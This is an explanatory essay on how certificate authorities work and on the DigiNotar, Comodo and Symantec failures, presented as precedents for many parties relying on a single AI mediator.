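# Certificate authority failures as precedents for relying on one AI mediator

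## How certificate authorities vouch for websites

A certificate authority (CA) is an organization that vouches for the identity of websites by signing certificates, which are short digital documents stating that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular site. Browsers, phones, servers and much other software carry a list of CAs whose signatures they accept. Nearly every encrypted connection on the web depends on a signature from one of these CAs, though most people who rely on a CA did not choose it and could not name it.

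Since 2011 several CAs have failed through break-ins, mistakes or misconduct. Each time, browser makers had to decide how quickly to stop accepting the CA's signatures and how many blameless sites to cut off as a result. The long public record of these failures shows what happens when many strangers depend on the same third party, so it is relevant to whether many agreements should rely on one AI mediator.

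### The problem a certificate solves

Web encryption uses pairs of keys. The owner of a pair publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature came from the holder of the private key, but can't tell from the signature who that holder is. When a browser opens a bank's site for the first time, it receives a public key over the network and can't tell from the key alone whether it belongs to the bank or an impostor. If the browser accepts an impostor's key, the connection is still encrypted, but the impostor can read everything the customer sends.

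The bank could hand out its key at a branch, but that does not scale to the web. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) notes that parties on the web may never have met and may not know of each other at all. A CA replaces the meeting by signing a certificate that contains the site's domain name, its public key and a period of validity. The certificate attests that whoever holds the matching private key controls the domain name, but it is not evidence that the business behind the name is honest.

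### One connection, step by step

The site's operator generates a key pair and sends the public key to a CA with a request for a certificate. The CA has to check that the requester controls the site's domain name. It often does this by asking the requester to publish a value the CA chooses, either on the site or in the site's records in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names into numerical addresses. If the check succeeds, the CA signs the certificate and the operator installs it on the server. No later step repeats the check, so a mistake in it carries through the rest of the process.

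Software directly trusts a CA's top-level certificate, called the root certificate. The CA seldom signs site certificates with the root's private key, its most valuable key, and can keep that key offline. It uses the root key to sign intermediate certificates, whose own keys sign the site certificates. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2013) point out in *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* that this arrangement also lets a CA delegate its signing power to other organizations, because an intermediate generally has all the signing privileges of the root.

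When a customer opens the bank's site, the browser and the server begin a handshake under TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https". The server presents its certificate together with the intermediate. The browser checks that the certificate's name matches the one the customer asked for and that its dates are valid, then follows the chain upwards. It uses the intermediate's public key to verify the signature on the site certificate, and the root's public key to verify the signature on the intermediate. The root is already on the browser's list. If any check fails, the browser shows a warning. Otherwise, the browser and server agree on a secret for the session, using the certified key to prove that the server is the bank's, and encrypt all traffic from then on.

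An attacker who wants to read that traffic has to put himself between the customer and the bank, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. He answers the customer as if he were the bank, opens his own connection to the real bank, and passes messages back and forth, reading or changing them as he likes. To do this he needs a position on the network, such as control of a Wi-Fi hotspot, a provider's equipment, or the DNS answers that direct the customer's traffic. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that about 60% of queries to the company's public DNS service travel in plain text, so that any machine along the way can read and alter them unnoticed.

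The position alone is of little use to him. He can replay the bank's genuine certificate, which is public, but the handshake fails because he lacks the matching private key. He can present a certificate he made himself, but the browser warns the customer because no trusted CA has signed it. A forged certificate signed by a trusted CA is just as useless without the position, since the customer's traffic never reaches him. If he has both, the browser completes all its checks and displays the connection as secure. Cloudflare adds that the victim's software must trust the particular CA that signed the forgery. Misissuance, the issuing of a certificate that the rules do not allow, therefore does not prove that anyone was deceived. Governments are also well placed to exploit a misissued certificate, because they can often give orders to network operators.

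### Any authority, any name

The browser checks that the chain ends at a root on its list, but not that the root belongs to the CA the bank hired. Any trusted CA can sign for any name unless a technical restriction prevents it. Durumeric and colleagues give the example of a German university, whose certificate for google.com would be technically as valid as one from Google itself if both held a trusted signing certificate. Hiring a careful CA therefore does not protect the bank from a careless one it has never dealt with. The handshake does not alert the bank when someone else has signed for its name, but the bank can now find out afterwards from the public logs of Certificate Transparency.

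A name constraint is a field in a CA's certificate that limits the domains for which the CA can sign certificates. Durumeric and colleagues found name constraints in seven of the 1,832 signing certificates that were valid on March 22, 2013, and three of those seven were labelled as tests. Of the other four, one limited an intermediate CA to domains that Intel owned, and another limited a Greek academic CA to four domain endings, including .gr and .edu.

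Many certificates carry the unrestricted power. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) puts the number of root CAs in the hundreds and describes each as a single point of failure. In 2021, Mozilla's *Improving the Quality of Publicly Trusted Intermediate CA Certificates with Enhanced Oversight* reported about 150 roots, with nearly 3,000 intermediates beneath them, for Firefox and the software library it uses. In 2013, 683 organizations in 57 countries held the 1,832 signing certificates, under 348 roots that Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla trusted between them.

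These totals do not measure growth, because they were counted differently. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the public internet 110 times over 14 months and counted what they could see across three lists, whereas Mozilla counted the intermediates it recognized under one. The new method matters more than the difference in totals, because in 2013 nobody outside the CAs could tell which organizations held an intermediate until a certificate signed with it turned up in use. Root CAs now undergo yearly audits and must list their intermediates in a public register, the Common CA Database.

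In the 2013 scans, more than 80% of the organizations with a signing certificate were not commercial CAs. They included libraries, museums and a religious institution, and many got their certificates from the German research network DFN. The scans found no evidence that DFN's members had misused their power to sign certificates. But 121 of the 348 roots, more than a third, had signed no site certificate that the researchers could find, so trusting them exposed every website to some risk for no visible benefit.

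Even the smallest CA could endanger every site, but three companies controlled 75% of the trusted certificates, and a single intermediate had signed 26% of them. If someone had stolen that intermediate's key, about a quarter of the sites using HTTPS would have needed new certificates immediately. This concentration had also made the largest CA very awkward to remove.

### Who keeps the lists

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the four root programs that decide which CAs most people's software trusts. Each company maintains a root store, the list of root certificates that its products accept. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, also lists Adobe and Oracle as owners of root stores. But products do not always use their maker's list. According to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Chrome uses Google's list on Windows, macOS, Linux and Android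 but not on iPhones, where Apple's policies prevent it. Mozilla's list has become the usual one on many Linux systems.

A root program sets the terms for a CA to join and stay on the list, and it can change them. The policy that Google Chrome (2026) issued in February limits the number of roots per CA owner and requires all existing CAs to support automation, as new CAs already had to. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that Chrome intends to stop trusting ECDSA P-256 CA keys, a widely used type, from March 15, 2027. Sites that depend on such a key will need a new certificate by then, or their visitors will see a full-page warning.

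Programs also hold root operators accountable for what others do under their roots. A CA can cross-sign another CA by signing its certificate, so that software that trusts the first also accepts the second. Mozilla notes that cross-signing in effect bypasses its admission process, so Mozilla holds the root's operator accountable for every certificate beneath the root, whoever signed it.

A program's most severe sanction is distrust, which means it stops accepting a CA's certificates, either at once or from a set date. Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers* reports that Chrome refused certificates issued on or after November 12, 2024 under the roots of the CA Entrust, and that Mozilla did the same for those issued from December 1. With a set date, sites can keep using their existing certificates until they expire, which gives them time to find another supplier. Entrust continued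 to sell certificates by arranging for them to be issued from the roots of another CA, SSL.com.

Each program formally governs only its own software, but hardly any site will buy a certificate that Chrome or Safari rejects, so one program's refusal can end a CA's business on the open web. The programs also influence the common rules. *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), from the Czech academic network CESNET, describes the CA/Browser Forum as primarily controlled by the four companies and explains that the Forum's rules gave a CA five days to revoke certificates it had issued in breach of its own policy.

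### Withdrawing a certificate

When browsers distrust a root, every site under it is affected. For a single bad certificate, the CA can instead revoke it, declaring it invalid before its expiry date. The holder may have lost the private key, or the CA may have made an error. A certificate is a signed file, and the CA cannot alter the copies on servers it does not control. It can only publish a notice elsewhere, which the browser has to learn of.

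The oldest form of notice is the certificate revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. APNIC reproduces one that the CA Let's Encrypt published on April 22, 2026. It held 1,562 entries, and the next edition was due nine days later, so a program that had saved a copy could miss a new revocation for more than a week. To check one certificate, a browser had to download the entire list while the user waited, so browsers typically skipped the check.

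Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends the CA one certificate's serial number instead of checking the list. The CA returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". A "good" reply means only that the CA has no record of revoking that number, and does not confirm that the CA ever issued the certificate. The query delays the connection and reveals to the CA who is visiting which site. It also makes browsers depend on the CA's servers, which must answer constantly. Let's Encrypt's servers handled about 340 billion requests a month at the start of 2025.

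If a browser refuses to connect whenever an OCSP query goes unanswered, a breakdown at the CA blocks access to sites with valid certificates. Many programs therefore "soft-fail", connecting as if the certificate were good. But a man in the middle can block the query, so the check fails in the very situation engineers designed it for. APNIC reports that Chrome has made no OCSP checks since 2012.

With OCSP stapling, the site's own server fetches the signed reply and delivers it with the certificate. That removes the delay and the leak of browsing habits, but an attacker with a revoked certificate can leave the reply out unless the browser requires one. Shorter lifetimes also help, because a certificate that expires soon needs revoking less often. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, the CA/Browser Forum approved a schedule in April 2025 that limits site certificates to 200 days from March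 15, 2026, with the maximum falling to 47 days by March 2029. Shorter lifetimes do little against an attacker who has the key of an intermediate, since he can sign a new certificate whenever the old one expires.

Browser makers have built their own certificate block lists, including Mozilla's OneCRL and Google's CRLSet. The maker sends the list to browsers in the background, and each browser checks its local copy instead of contacting the CA. In October 2026, browser makers used these lists to block eight intermediates of the Indian CA eMudhra. The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates* reports that Mozilla's block reached Firefox in under three hours.

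A block list protects only the software that receives it, and many payment systems, background services and command-line tools that rely on certificates have no way to receive one. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* tested curl, a tool for fetching web content that comes with macOS, and found that it still accepted the eMudhra chain after Apple had blocked it. Curl reads its roots from a separate file and does not check revocation data. Even an application's programmer may not know whether a library, the language runtime or the operating system checks its certificates. A successful test in a browser does not show how a service running behind it checks certificates.

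Copying a root list can also introduce errors. Mozilla warns that some developers extract roots directly from a file in its source code, which also contains certificates that Mozilla has marked as distrusted. A script that ignores those marks can trust these certificates, including those of DigiNotar, the Dutch CA that intruders broke into in 2011. Programs that ignore revocation can still be protected by deleting the root itself, but only where somebody updates the list. Mint's *eMudhra intermediate CA certificates compromised* (2026) gives the need to protect such programs as the reason Mozilla removed an eMudhra root and Google scheduled the same step.

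### Terms for the comparison with AI

A CA is a trusted intermediary, which means that a relationship between other parties depends on it to act honestly and correctly. A relying party is a person or program that acts on what the intermediary attests, whether or not it chose the intermediary. An AI mediator is an AI system that helps parties reach, interpret or settle an agreement and that they rely on to be impartial. Correlated failures occur together because they share a cause. For example, one stolen signing key can expose thousands of unrelated websites to impersonation on the same day.

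## The DigiNotar breach of 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold certificates for websites, for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and for the Dutch government's online services. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to sign hundreds of forged certificates, and in August someone used one of them to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in on July 19 but told neither its customers nor the authorities. The forgery became public on August 28, and a court declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

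DigiNotar hired the security firm Fox-IT on August 30, and from September 3 the firm also worked for the Dutch interior ministry. In *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the breach from disk images of 265 systems. They caution that the intruder tampered with some of this evidence and may have tampered with more.

### The break-in

DigiNotar ran a number of separate CAs, each with its own key, on eight servers. The servers stood in a locked inner room behind a hand scanner and a PIN code. A second employee had to check each request before the company issued a certificate. The private keys were in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs with them. To activate a key, an employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a code. The servers had no direct connection to the internet.

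On June 17 the intruder instead broke in over the network, through two public web servers that ran outdated software with known security holes. (Hoogstraaten and colleagues leave open whether "the intruder" was one person or several.) From there he reached the office network and, on July 1, the part of the network that held the CA servers. The firewall between the parts of the network had many exceptions, and he routed his connections through machines he already controlled. He could then operate the CA servers through their normal screens, much as an employee would. He first tried to create certificates on July 2 and first succeeded on July 10.

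The smartcards did not stop the intruder, because some of the keys were always active. A CA has to sign a new revocation list at regular intervals, and DigiNotar had automated this for several of its CAs. Anyone who controlled the server could use an active key without touching the card.

DigiNotar discovered the forgeries on July 19, after staff repaired a broken routine test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its back-office records. They revoked the forged certificates they could identify. The next day they found more, along with a message from the intruder, who created another 124 that day, according to the logs. An outside security firm reported on July 27 that he had compromised a web server and one of the CA servers. By the end of the month DigiNotar believed it had contained the incident.

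Fox-IT later found that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers. It listed 531 forged certificates with 53 different common names, the field that usually holds a website's address. Forty-six were internet domains, including those of Google, Skype, Facebook, Twitter, the Tor anonymity network and the CIA. The other seven were the names of CAs. The intruder's message contained a phrase that investigators had also found after a March break-in at another CA, Comodo.

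The figure of 531 is a minimum. The investigators recognized forgeries by names unlikely to belong to DigiNotar customers, such as those of Iranian dissident sites and foreign intelligence services. A forged certificate for an ordinary Dutch company would not have stood out. They also found 236 serial numbers in the servers' databases that they could not match with any certificate or log entry.

### Counting the people exposed

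The forged google.com certificate, issued on July 10, was a wildcard certificate, valid for any subdomain of google.com, including Gmail's. To use it, the attacker had to direct users to his own server, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues think he most likely did so by DNS cache poisoning. DNS servers temporarily save answers from other DNS servers. An attacker who floods one with forged answers may get it to save a false address for google.com and give that address to everyone who asks until the entry expires.

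Two patterns support this explanation. The interceptions rose and fell in sharp peaks, as they would if false entries kept expiring and the attacker kept replacing them. They also affected some people in Iran who were using foreign proxies or encrypted tunnels. Equipment that only intercepted passing traffic should have missed those users, but false entries could still reach them because their computers, by default, looked up addresses through a local DNS server. The investigators could not settle the question without detailed knowledge of Iran's networks.

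The count of those affected comes from the logs of DigiNotar's own status server. A browser that received the forged certificate checked its status with DigiNotar through OCSP, as it would for any DigiNotar certificate. The server logged the time, the serial number and the IP address the query came from. Google had never installed this certificate on its servers, so each query came either from someone testing the forgery or from a browser that had received it while trying to reach Google.

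The first three queries in the log from browsers checking the forged certificate came within one hour on July 30, from an Iranian address that had also connected to one of DigiNotar's hacked web servers. (The report's timeline puts the first query on July 27.) Large numbers followed from August 4. By the evening of August 29, when DigiNotar revoked the certificate, its server had answered 654,313 queries from 298,140 different IP addresses with "good", meaning the certificate was valid. The server gave that answer for any serial number it had no record of revoking.

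About 95% of this traffic came from Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues apply that figure to IP addresses in their summary and to queries (634,665 of 665,974) in the body of the report. They sampled the addresses outside Iran and found mainly proxies, Tor exit nodes and similar relays, which people in Iran could have been using. The queries came through 143 separate networks, so the attacker does not seem to have targeted a short list of individuals.

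The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people, because a household or office can share one address and one person can use several. Some older browsers, such as Internet Explorer 6, did not send OCSP queries at all, so their users are missing from the count. DigiNotar's server logged the queries only because the attacker let them through. If he had blocked them, many browsers would have connected anyway.

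The total may not include every interception. The server also returned "good" for 545 queries about eight other serial numbers for which the investigators could find no certificate. An OCSP query does not contain the website's name, so they could not tell which sites these certificates were for. They suggest that the queries may have come from small attacks or tests by the attacker.

The attacker could probably read the victims' email and collect their passwords. He could also copy login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in, and use them to open a mailbox directly. He could then reset the owner's passwords for services such as Facebook and Twitter. Revoking the certificate did not undo any of this. Fox-IT did not have the data from Google that might have shown whether anyone used the stolen logins.

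### How Chrome caught the forgery

On August 28 a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline wrote on a Google help forum that Chrome had shown a certificate warning and refused to open Gmail. He posted the certificate's details, and other users soon reported the same problem.

Chrome had detected the forgery through pinning, in which a browser has a built-in list of the keys to expect for a particular site. The forged certificate passed all the ordinary checks, but for Google's domains Chrome also compared the keys in the certificate chain with Google's own list. DigiNotar's key was not on it, so Chrome blocked the connection.

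A signature from just any trusted CA is not enough for a pinned site. Google could arrange this easily because it made both the browser and the website. Chrome's protection covered only Google's domains, so it would not have flagged the forged certificates for Skype or Facebook. Someone who opened Gmail in a browser without Google's pins would also have seen no warning.

Even with pinning, 24 days passed between the start of the mass interception and the forum post. Chrome could protect its users by refusing the connection, but Google learned of the attack only when users described what they had seen. Google had no public record to search for certificates in its name, because Certificate Transparency, developed partly in response to this case, did not yet exist.

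Govcert, the Dutch government's computer emergency team, heard the news from its German counterpart, Cert-Bund, at about 12:30 on August 29. Govcert contacted DigiNotar at once, and the revocation took effect shortly after seven that evening.

### Why every certificate had to go

After revoking one certificate, DigiNotar could not determine from its own records what else the intruder had signed, because the CA software kept its logs on servers where he had gained full administrative rights. Fox-IT found that he had deleted or altered database records. Suspicious log entries could still point to a forged certificate, but the absence of such entries could not rule one out. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe how he might have removed every trace by saving a copy of the database and logs, issuing certificates, and then restoring the copy.

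The log still had an entry for the google.com forgery, but the certificate itself was gone from the database, as were 198 others on Fox-IT's list. The log did not include serial numbers, which a CA needs to revoke certificates. The forgery's serial number survived only in a deleted file, with nothing to connect it to Google. The staff who revoked forgeries in July therefore missed the most important one, and could revoke it only after a victim had posted it on the internet.

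The hardware module's log might have provided independent evidence, but it was erased whenever someone switched the module off, which had happened before Fox-IT arrived. A written record of when each smartcard was in use could also have cleared some of the CAs, but DigiNotar had none. The investigators could rule out forgeries for only one CA, which issued certificates for electronic payments in shops. Its smartcard had reportedly been in a vault for the whole period, so its key had never been active while the intruder was in the network.

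A DigiNotar certificate dated before June 17, when the break-in began, might still have been forged. Fox-IT could not exclude that the CA software allowed the intruder to copy an existing certificate, including its serial number and dates, but substitute his own public key. Such a copy could carry a date from 2010 and a valid DigiNotar signature, and a browser would have no original to compare it with. DigiNotar could not revoke the copy without also revoking the genuine certificate, because revocation works by serial number and both would have the same one.

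This possibility also ruled out the milder response that browsers later used with Entrust, which was to reject new certificates but accept existing ones until they expired. That works only if nobody can backdate a certificate. After the DigiNotar break-in, the date on a certificate was no more reliable than the logs.

A stricter status server did not solve the problem either. From September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar's server returned "revoked" for every serial number missing from the company's records. This blocked unknown forgeries in software that checked the server, but the server would still have returned "good" for a forgery that copied a genuine certificate's serial number.

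Fox-IT never found a backdated copy, but it argued for revoking everything because nobody could rule out such copies. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that the technical standard for certificates requires the same response even when the compromise of a CA and its private key is only suspected. They concluded that all certificates from the affected CAs had to be revoked and that software makers had to remove those CAs from their lists.

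When DigiNotar's remaining public certificates were revoked on November 1, the Dutch tax administration kept the ones that one of its systems used to exchange data. It had added other security measures and accepted the remaining risk, which it considered minimal. It could do this because it knew where its certificates were in use and could protect those connections in other ways, whereas a browser maker could not do the same for millions of users it didn't know.

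### The threat to Dutch government services

The interception had harmed people in Iran, but removing DigiNotar would mainly affect the Netherlands. DigiNotar was one of several companies that issued certificates under the Dutch state's own root certificate, through a program called PKIoverheid. These certificates secured vehicle and property registration, as well as DigiD, the system citizens use to log in to government services. They also secured automatic exchanges between computers, where nobody was present to click past a warning.

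On August 30 DigiNotar told Govcert that the intruder had compromised only the certificates DigiNotar sold under its own brand. Three days later Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out that the government certificates had been compromised too. The intruder had been on the server that managed them, and the investigators found two serial numbers there that they could not explain, though they did not find a forged government certificate.

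*Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a review by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), describes the government's response almost hour by hour. On the evening of September 2, ministers decided to withdraw the state's trust in DigiNotar and take over its operations, and the board of its American owner, Vasco, agreed. That night the interior minister told the press that he could not guarantee the reliability of government websites. The state was in charge of DigiNotar from ten the next morning.

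The Dutch government took over DigiNotar just after declaring it untrustworthy because thousands of organizations still depended on its certificates and needed time to get new ones from other suppliers. Officials also feared that browser makers would otherwise reject every certificate under the Dutch state's root, including those from companies that the intruder had never touched. They hoped to save the rest of the state's certificate program by isolating DigiNotar.

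Microsoft planned to release a Windows update on September 6 that would block all DigiNotar certificates, including the government ones, and cut the transition short. Dutch officials expected this to interrupt traffic between computers across the country, with payments, taxes, the courts, the population register, welfare, student finance, and the police most at risk. They also saw that they would lose the public's trust if they called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, but that calling them unsafe might itself cause the disruption.

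The government asked Microsoft to delay the update. The inspectorate reports that Microsoft hesitated because it did not want to fall behind other companies that were already protecting their users. On the morning of September 5, it agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for a week, with the automatic version to follow on September 13. An accompanying notice stated that organizations still using DigiNotar certificates could choose not to install it. Microsoft refused to issue a joint press release with the government because doing so might suggest that a state was influencing its security decisions.

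The delay gave Dutch organizations another week to replace their certificates. During that week, Windows computers in the Netherlands kept accepting certificates that the update would have blocked, unless their owners chose to install it. The inspectorate does not mention any attacker deceiving anyone in the Netherlands that week. But nobody could count the forged certificates, so the government could not measure the risk it was accepting to avoid a foreseeable disruption.

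The replacement went fairly well. DigiD had new certificates by September 6, and the government announced that people could safely use it again. Banks reported no problems. Amsterdam had problems after the optional update, and the vehicle authority lost its connection to post offices. Some municipalities did not have their systems in order, so the government formed seven specialist teams to help them. Lawyers still had about 13,000 certificates to replace on September 8. The inspectorate judged the national crisis response effective, but its review did not cover how municipalities and businesses carried out the work.

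Dependence on DigiNotar also hindered the investigation. Fox-IT could not examine two systems because the tax and customs administration needed them to keep running. DigiNotar's government certificates stayed in force until September 28, almost four weeks after the minister withdrew his trust in them.

In an October 2011 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, one member pointed out that citizens and businesses had been obliged to use some of the unreliable sites, such as the tax office's. The organizations that ran those sites had often paid little attention to the risk. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined how the government protected its digital communication with citizens. According to the trade publication Computable, the board's June 2012 report found that senior officials were responsible for digital security but too far removed from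 it to manage it. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, an audit of the state's own conduct, adds that the criteria for supervision had been unclear.

### The cost of keeping quiet

Forty days passed between DigiNotar's discovery of the break-in and the forum post that made it public. DigiNotar may have had an earlier warning. Computable (2011) reports that the cabinet blamed the company for not speaking up when it first detected an attempted intrusion on June 19, a month before the discovery date in Fox-IT's final report. DigiNotar filed a police report on September 5, after the state had taken over.

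DigiNotar's silence mattered most in the last days of July. On July 28 it learned that someone at an Iranian address had checked the status of a forged Yahoo certificate, so it knew that someone outside the company had at least one forgery. The mass interception of Google users began a week later. If warned, browser makers could have used that week to remove DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, as most did within days of learning about the break-in. Updates take time to reach users, so a warning in July would not have protected everyone. But it could have protected many of the 298,140 addresses in the log, since nearly all of them appear after August 3.

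DigiNotar's own equipment also held evidence of the attack throughout August. Its status server was receiving hundreds of thousands of queries about a serial number that did not appear in the company's records. Comparing the queried serial numbers with those records would have revealed the forgery without relying on Chrome. Fox-IT set up such a comparison on the day it was hired, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend it to other CAs.

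A CA in this position has a strong reason to say nothing. DigiNotar lost its business within weeks of the disclosure, and it might have expected this in July. While it believed it had contained the break-in, silence could look like the way to save the company and spare its customers a disruption. But DigiNotar was relying on records that the intruder had been able to change, and its silence kept browser makers and governments from judging the danger for themselves.

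ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, an early assessment by the European Union's network security agency, listed the failure to report the attack immediately as the first of its three main concerns. It estimated that the eavesdropping had lasted almost two months, but the server log in Fox-IT's final report shows about one month for the google.com certificate. Dutch law did not then require companies to report security breaches. After the crisis, the lower house of parliament passed a motion asking the government to require this of organizations involved in information systems vital to society.

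## Comodo and Symantec, too widely used to remove at once

Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days of learning about its break-in. Earlier in 2011, an attacker had obtained forged certificates from Comodo, one of the largest CAs, but browsers continued to trust it. Browser makers removed Symantec, another of the largest, from their trusted lists in 2018, after a transition of more than a year. They can therefore remove a large CA if they have time, but neither Comodo nor Symantec forced them to remove one overnight. The record doesn't support some critics' broader conclusion that a CA with enough customers is safe from removal whatever it does.

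### A partner's account at Comodo

Comodo left some of the checking of certificate requests to registration authorities (RAs), partner companies that confirmed a customer's right to a domain and then ordered the certificate through an account at Comodo. On March 15, 2011, an attacker who had broken into the systems of an RA in southern Europe logged in to its account with its username and password. According to Comodo's incident report (2011), he added a new user to the account for himself and seemed to have come with a list of targets.

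Between six and eight that evening he ordered nine certificates. Three were for Yahoo's login page, two for Google's search and mail sites, and one each for the login pages of Skype and Microsoft's Live service. Another was for Mozilla's add-ons site, which an attacker could have impersonated to trick people into installing malicious software. The ninth was for "global trustee", which is not a domain name.

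An internal check at Comodo caught the orders while the attacker was still using the account. Comodo suspended the account and revoked all nine certificates within hours. It knows he received at least one of them, for Yahoo, because he tried it on a server in Iran. By then, Comodo's status server was already reporting it as revoked. Comodo said he never reached the signing keys. He had misused an ordering system whose records showed which certificates he had ordered.

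Stradling, writing as a Comodo employee in *TB2F CAs as (un)official browser policy* (2015), maintains that the company told the major browser makers the same day. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) dates Comodo's notice to Mozilla to 9:47 p.m. GMT on March 16, about a day after the orders. Three hours later, Google's programmers had added a list of blocked serial numbers to Chrome's code. Google released the update on March 17, and Mozilla released one for Firefox on March 22. Both companies built the list into the browser because a man in the middle could block an ordinary revocation check.

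The public had to wait longer to learn of the attack. On the evening of March 16, Jacob Appelbaum noticed the unexplained serial numbers in Chrome's code. He was a developer at the Tor Project, which makes an anonymity network and its own browser. He searched the revocation lists of nearly every CA and found the numbers on Comodo's. The Tor Project's *Detecting Certificate Authority compromises and web browser collusion* (2011) recounts that he agreed to Mozilla's request to keep quiet until its update was ready. He criticized Comodo for waiting eight days to disclose the attack and for warning only the "principal" browser makers, which did not include Tor.

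Comodo wanted the delay, and Stradling recalls that one browser maker also asked for a week to prepare and test its patch. Mozilla kept silent because it feared that an attacker who knew he had been discovered would block its security updates, but it later called its silence the wrong decision.

Comodo then stopped letting any partner validate requests. Comodo's Robin Alden announced the change on a mailing list, and Kyle Hamilton replied that he still opposed keeping the company in Mozilla's root program (Alden and Hamilton, 2011). On March 26 someone tried to get in through another reseller's account, and Comodo reports that its new controls stopped the attempt.

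### Why browsers kept Comodo

Mozilla defended the different treatment on the facts of the two breaches. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for dropping DigiNotar: it had told Mozilla nothing for six weeks, nobody knew how many forgeries existed, and attackers were already using them. Comodo had detected, contained and reported its forgeries promptly. Laurie (2015), in *TB2F CAs as (un)official browser policy*, adds that the Comodo attacker had only a partner's login, while the DigiNotar intruder controlled the CA itself. (TB2F stands for "too big to fail".)

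These differences determined which remedies could work. A browser could block every forged certificate Comodo had found by blocking nine serial numbers, and Comodo's records gave it good reason to believe there were no others. DigiNotar could not supply a complete list of its forged certificates. Stradling (2011), in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, concludes that Comodo regained control and DigiNotar lost it. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the DigiNotar investigation supports it.

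The rival explanation is that Comodo had too many customers to be removed at once. All nine forgeries came from its UTN-USERFirst-Hardware root. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that this root had directly signed 85,440 certificates for public websites by August 2010 (EFF 2011). It had also delegated authority to 50 other CAs, which covered a further 120,000 domains. Mozilla's *CA/Comodo Misissuance Response* estimates that distrusting the root would have affected 205,000 sites, or 13% of those using encryption, although some could have stayed reachable through cross-signing by other CAs.

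Comodo had issued the fraudulent certificates directly from its root, so browser makers could not block an intermediate certificate and keep trusting the rest of Comodo. Mozilla later asked Comodo to give each registration authority its own intermediate, so that a future failure at one would endanger only that authority's customers.

Mozilla's own account shows that size influenced its decisions. It did not advise users to remove Comodo's certificates themselves because this might break a significant part of the legitimate web. Appelbaum (2011), in *SSL CA compromise in the wild*, also suspected a commercial motive, since people whose browser rejects a site may switch to a browser that opens it. The Register (2011) compared the big CAs to Citigroup and AIG, which the US government rescued because it thought their collapse would do too much damage.

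Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist in Auckland, repeated the charge in 2015, when Mozilla was considering removing a CA that was late with an audit. Mozilla had checked that few people would notice, since the CA's root accounted for only about one in a million of the certificate checks that Firefox reported. Gutmann complained that Comodo had let in Iranian hackers and suffered no consequences. Laurie's list of differences was a reply to Gutmann.

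DigiNotar was smaller than Comodo and also handled its 2011 breach far worse, so either difference could explain why only DigiNotar was removed. Comodo's containment of its breach would have justified keeping it, even to a browser maker that ignored market share. Mozilla did accept considerable disruption in the Netherlands when it dropped DigiNotar. Comodo's size had more effect on the other options browser makers had. It made removal an impractical threat, so Comodo had little to fear from a browser maker that thought it had been careless.

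If Comodo's root key had been stolen, the response would have helped tell the two explanations apart. According to EFF, browser makers would have had to choose between blocking the root, which would cause outages at tens or hundreds of thousands of sites, and leaving every site open to impersonation for an extended period. In the discussion under Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement, Mozilla security engineer Daniel Veditz justified the removal by arguing that DigiNotar endangered many times more people than its removal would harm. A stolen key is about as dangerous at a small CA as at a large one, since either can sign for any site. But the harm from removal grows with the number of customers, so Veditz's argument is weaker for larger CAs.

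### The staged removal of Symantec

Symantec had grown through acquisitions to an estimated 30% of the certificate market, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017). It sold certificates under its own name and as VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust, RapidSSL and Equifax. In 2015 its staff issued test certificates for domains, including Google's, without asking the owners. Google responded by requiring Symantec to enter all new certificates in public Certificate Transparency logs from June 1, 2016.

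In January 2017 a post on a public security forum pointed out more questionable Symantec certificates. According to the technology site gHacks, Google investigated and concluded that Symantec had let several outside organizations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about the weaknesses. Google counted 30,000 improperly issued certificates, while Symantec admitted to 127.

The dispute is partly about who bears the burden of proof. If nobody can show that a partner checked its customers properly, every certificate it approved is in doubt, even if nearly all of them went to the rightful owners. The number that can be shown to be wrong will be much smaller. The number in doubt matters more to a browser maker, which has to decide whether to rely on the CA's checks in future.

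At the end of July 2017, after months of public debate, Google settled on a plan that would remove all of Symantec's existing roots from Chrome in stages. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced it to the wider public on September 11. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records how Google carried out the early stages:

- Chrome 65 refused certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after December 1, 2017. New ones had to come from systems that an independent company operated.
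- Chrome 66 refused those issued before June 1, 2016, which Google considered the riskiest. This version reached a test audience on March 15, 2018, and was due to reach most users on April 17.

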